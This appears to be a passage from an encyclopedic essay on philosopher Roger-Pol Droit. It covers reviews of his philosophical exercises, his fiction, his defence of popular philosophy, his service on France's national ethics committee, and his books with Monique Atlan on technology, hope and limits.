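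The *Eureka Street* reviewer enjoyed the book but saw no need for the word "philosophy" in its title. The reviewer pointed out that people can see the world differently and be wrong, and gave the example of a pupil who knew the Earth was round but thought we live on the inside. This is a serious difficulty for the exercises, because they give readers a new way of looking at something but no way to tell whether it is better than the old one.

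Dillon (2002) was harsher in *101 Experiments in the Philosophy of Everyday Life*, his review of the English translation for *The Independent*. He called the book "a superior example" of its type but found "philosophical kitsch" throughout the genre, which treats bafflement as enough to make someone a thinker. He also noticed how much leisure the experiments assume. Droit's imagined reader has open fires and an uncle in the provinces with old toys in his attic. Dillon concluded that such books may sell a fantasy of the philosopher's unhurried life. That may explain part of their appeal, but many of the experiments take only minutes and cost nothing.

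### Fiction

In *Roger-Pol Droit en dix lignes*, Droit groups *101 expériences*, his book of exercises, with his stories and novels, as writing halfway between poetry and reflection. *Dernières nouvelles des choses* (2003), his diary of a year spent trying to learn something from everyday objects, also belongs in this group. It moves from surprise through panic to calm. In 2014 he adapted it for the stage and performed it alone at the Théâtre du Rond-Point in Paris.

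His later fiction has philosophers as characters. In *Et si Platon revenait…* (2018), Plato and Socrates appear in the twenty-first century. *Monsieur, je ne vous aime point* (2019) is a novel about the impossible friendship between Voltaire and Rousseau. Its title, "Sir, I do not like you", echoes a letter Rousseau sent Voltaire in 1760.

Thomas thinks this does more than hold readers' attention. Droit's research on India had started from the assumption that imagination, as well as reason, shapes what philosophers write. If so, a story can show a side of their thinking that a summary of their arguments leaves out. However, in a text called "Hegel in his underpants", Droit writes that biography cannot explain a philosopher's thought and that anyone who wants to understand it must read the works.

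### Should philosophers write for everyone?

Droit takes the phrase "in everyone's language" from Bergson, and Thomas finds two reasons in Droit's books why philosophers should express ideas in that language. The first is that the sciences have become so specialised and technical that researchers in one can hardly follow another, and nobody can survey them all. Someone has to carry ideas between them, and Droit thinks this falls especially to philosophers because, strictly speaking, they belong to no established discipline.

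Droit's second reason is that philosophy begins in astonishment at things everyone encounters, such as language or the fact of existing, so its questions belong to everyone. He accepts that some philosophy can't be put in ordinary words, but insists that the essential part must be, or philosophy would lose something essential to it.

Thomas then describes Droit's method. Droit restates a thinker's position as faithfully as he can and shows which opponents it was aimed at, so that readers see a dispute rather than a list of doctrines. He draws readers in with stories. *Humain*, written with the journalist Monique Atlan, is told like an investigation and follows the pair from one researcher to the next. His jokes also have a serious purpose. He praises the "heroism of the pun" because a pun breaks the normal connection between sound and sense and reminds people how thin the surface of language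 is. This helps explain why he began a column on Fourier's social theory with a misspelled letter.

Droit uses all these devices to prompt what he calls the *pas de côté*, or sidestep, the small change of viewpoint with which he says thinking begins. A sidestep can be as small as repeating the word "door" until it turns into noise, or it can take someone from one discipline to another, from a theory to a story, or from one mood to its opposite.

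The classic objection to popularizing philosophy comes from Hegel. In 1802 he answered the German "popular philosophers", who wanted to make philosophy intelligible to everybody, by saying that it is esoteric by nature and not meant for the common people. He allowed that they might raise themselves to its level, but said it must not lower itself to theirs. Half a century earlier, Denis Diderot had urged his fellow writers to hurry to make philosophy popular, and Droit often cites him as a model.

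Thomas answers Hegel partly on Hegel's own terms, arguing that if people can rise to philosophy, the practical question is how to help them do so without giving up rigour. He thinks this is harder than it looks, because a writer needs to master an argument before putting it briefly and without assuming any background. He also admits that the main danger is giving readers conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Droit responds by offering his introductions as accurate "starting points" that readers should leave behind. In *Esprit d'enfance* he adds that astonishment is only the beginning, and that concepts and proofs have to follow.

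This is a reasonable defence of *Maîtres à penser*, where a reader who likes the squirrel example can go on to read James. It is less convincing for *101 expériences*, where the exercise ends with a sensation and the reader must look elsewhere for the concepts and proofs. Droit has said that anyone who reflects "methodically" on how they think is doing philosophy. By that standard, repeating a word twenty times becomes philosophy only if the reader then asks why the meaning disappeared. Thomas, writing in a journal issue devoted to Droit, offers no evidence of how many readers ask that question.

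## How did he come to write about technology and artificial intelligence?

Droit came to technology through medical ethics and his interest in how people define the human, rather than through computing. He had an early contact with the digital world in an administrative job from January to May 2003, when, according to *Roger-Pol Droit en détail…*, he studied the creation of a digital library of philosophy for the education minister. Technology took a larger place in his work from 2007, when he joined the national ethics committee in March and warned about genetic screening, cloning and surveillance in *Généalogie des barbares* that autumn.

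His views on artificial intelligence are much harder to establish. Neither his CV nor *Le Monde*'s profile of him mentions the subject, and his general remarks on technology don't show whether he believes machines can think or how he would regulate them.

### The national ethics committee

The Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which President François Mitterrand created in 1983, advises on ethical questions in the life sciences and health. Its members include doctors, scientists, philosophers and lawyers. It publishes opinions but can't make law. The CNRS appointed Droit to replace Marie-Odile Goulet-Cazé, the head of his unit at Villejuif, on the committee. He had published no major work on medicine or technology, so he probably owed his seat to his standing as a CNRS philosopher.

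He stayed on the committee until 2013, and in those years it issued opinions on biometric identification, computerised medical records, surrogacy, brain imaging and the end of life. Some of these already raised questions about data, such as who may collect measurements of a person's body and what others may do with them. But the opinions are collective, so they aren't good evidence of Droit's own views, and the one on biometrics came out within months of his arrival. The committee had no separate body for digital technology until 2019, when the government had a pilot committee on digital ethics set up under the main committee's auspices.

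Droit later discussed ethics in practice with Philippe Ungar in *Entretien en podcast avec Philippe Ungar*. Ungar introduces the conversation by asking how to act ethically when it is hard to tell which values are at stake and what is urgent. He also asks what kind of clarity a philosopher can bring to public debate. These questions suit a committee that has to advise on a technique before anyone knows all its effects.

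### Humain

Droit's main work on technology is *Humain*, which he and Monique Atlan published while he was still on the committee. Its subtitle translates as "a philosophical inquiry into these revolutions that change our lives". *Roger-Pol Droit, parrain de la collection « Le Monde de la philosophie »* describes the book as a vast inquiry into how technical change affects our conceptions of the human, and attributes it to his wish to connect the history of thought with the present. The book is long, with a bibliography on pages 529 to 542 according to its catalogue entry, Open Library's *Humain* (2012).

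As in Droit's books on Buddhism and barbarians, the subject is how people picture themselves, but here the challenge to that picture comes from new techniques, not foreign peoples. This time the evidence comes from researchers whom Atlan and Droit interviewed. A historian can check an old text against the scholarship its author had available, but researchers' predictions about the future can't yet be checked.

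How technology alters the idea of the human is also a different question from whether a machine is conscious. A machine that does something people thought only humans could do may change their idea of what is special about humans, even if it understands nothing. So an inquiry like *Humain* can make a lot of progress without settling what, if anything, a machine experiences. It can't settle that question anyway, because a change in what people believe about themselves isn't evidence about the machine.

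Atlan and Droit were also due to discuss the subject before a live audience in Paris on 22 March 2014. Their talk, "Quel humain pour demain ?" ("What kind of human for tomorrow?"), was to be held at the Grande Loge de France, a Masonic organisation, followed by questions and a signing of *Humain*. The announcement on gadlu.info placed the talk in a series on secularism and living together, which suggests that the organisers saw the future of the human as a civic question as well as a scientific one.

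### Hope and limits

The pair's next two books are about hope and limits, and technology is at most a secondary theme in them. In *L'espoir a-t-il un avenir ?* (2016), Atlan and Droit trace hope from Greek, Jewish and Christian sources to the age of revolutions. They argue that hope has always depended on a desire for the future and is now running short because people are obsessed with the immediate present. They call hope a "thinking emotion" and, unlike the many philosophers who distrusted it, consider it vital as long as it is lucid and moderate.

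The argument about lucid hope could apply to technology, where people often talk about the future as either a promise or a catastrophe. Such hope would have to fit the evidence about what a technique can do. But the argument is about an attitude, and two people who share that attitude could still disagree about whether to permit a particular technique.

Some people see limits as a straitjacket and others as a protection. According to the bookseller's summary on leslibraires.ca, *Le sens des limites* (2021), by Atlan and Droit, surveys the idea of limits through the history of Western thought and concludes that limits are necessary, as long as they are open, mobile and negotiated.

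That position has consequences for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. If limits are necessary but must be open to revision, people shouldn't keep one just because it is natural or remove one just because engineers can. French bioethics law already works somewhat like this. Parliament passed the first bioethics laws in 1994 and has revised them several times since, including in 2011, when Droit was on the CCNE.

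The weakness of "negotiated" is that it describes how to set a limit, but not where to put it or who takes part. Future generations, for example, would live with the results of heritable genetic changes but can't negotiate.

The polemicist Éric Zemmour, who ran for president from the far right the following year, criticised the book on different grounds. In *Un éloge des limites qui s’arrête à mi-gué*, his review for *Le Figaro*, Zemmour (2021) called it a fascinating philosophical walk and a salutary attempt to rethink limits, but also faint-hearted. He thought the authors were using a favourite trick of the left: people on the left who want to get off the "mad train" of progressivism can't just pull the alarm as a conservative would, so they invent two equal extremes and take the reasonable path between them.

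Zemmour is right that a middle position isn't correct just because it is in the middle, but on technology, at least, both sides exist. Transhumanists want to overcome biological limits, and Zemmour himself complained that Atlan and Droit had stopped halfway in defending limits.
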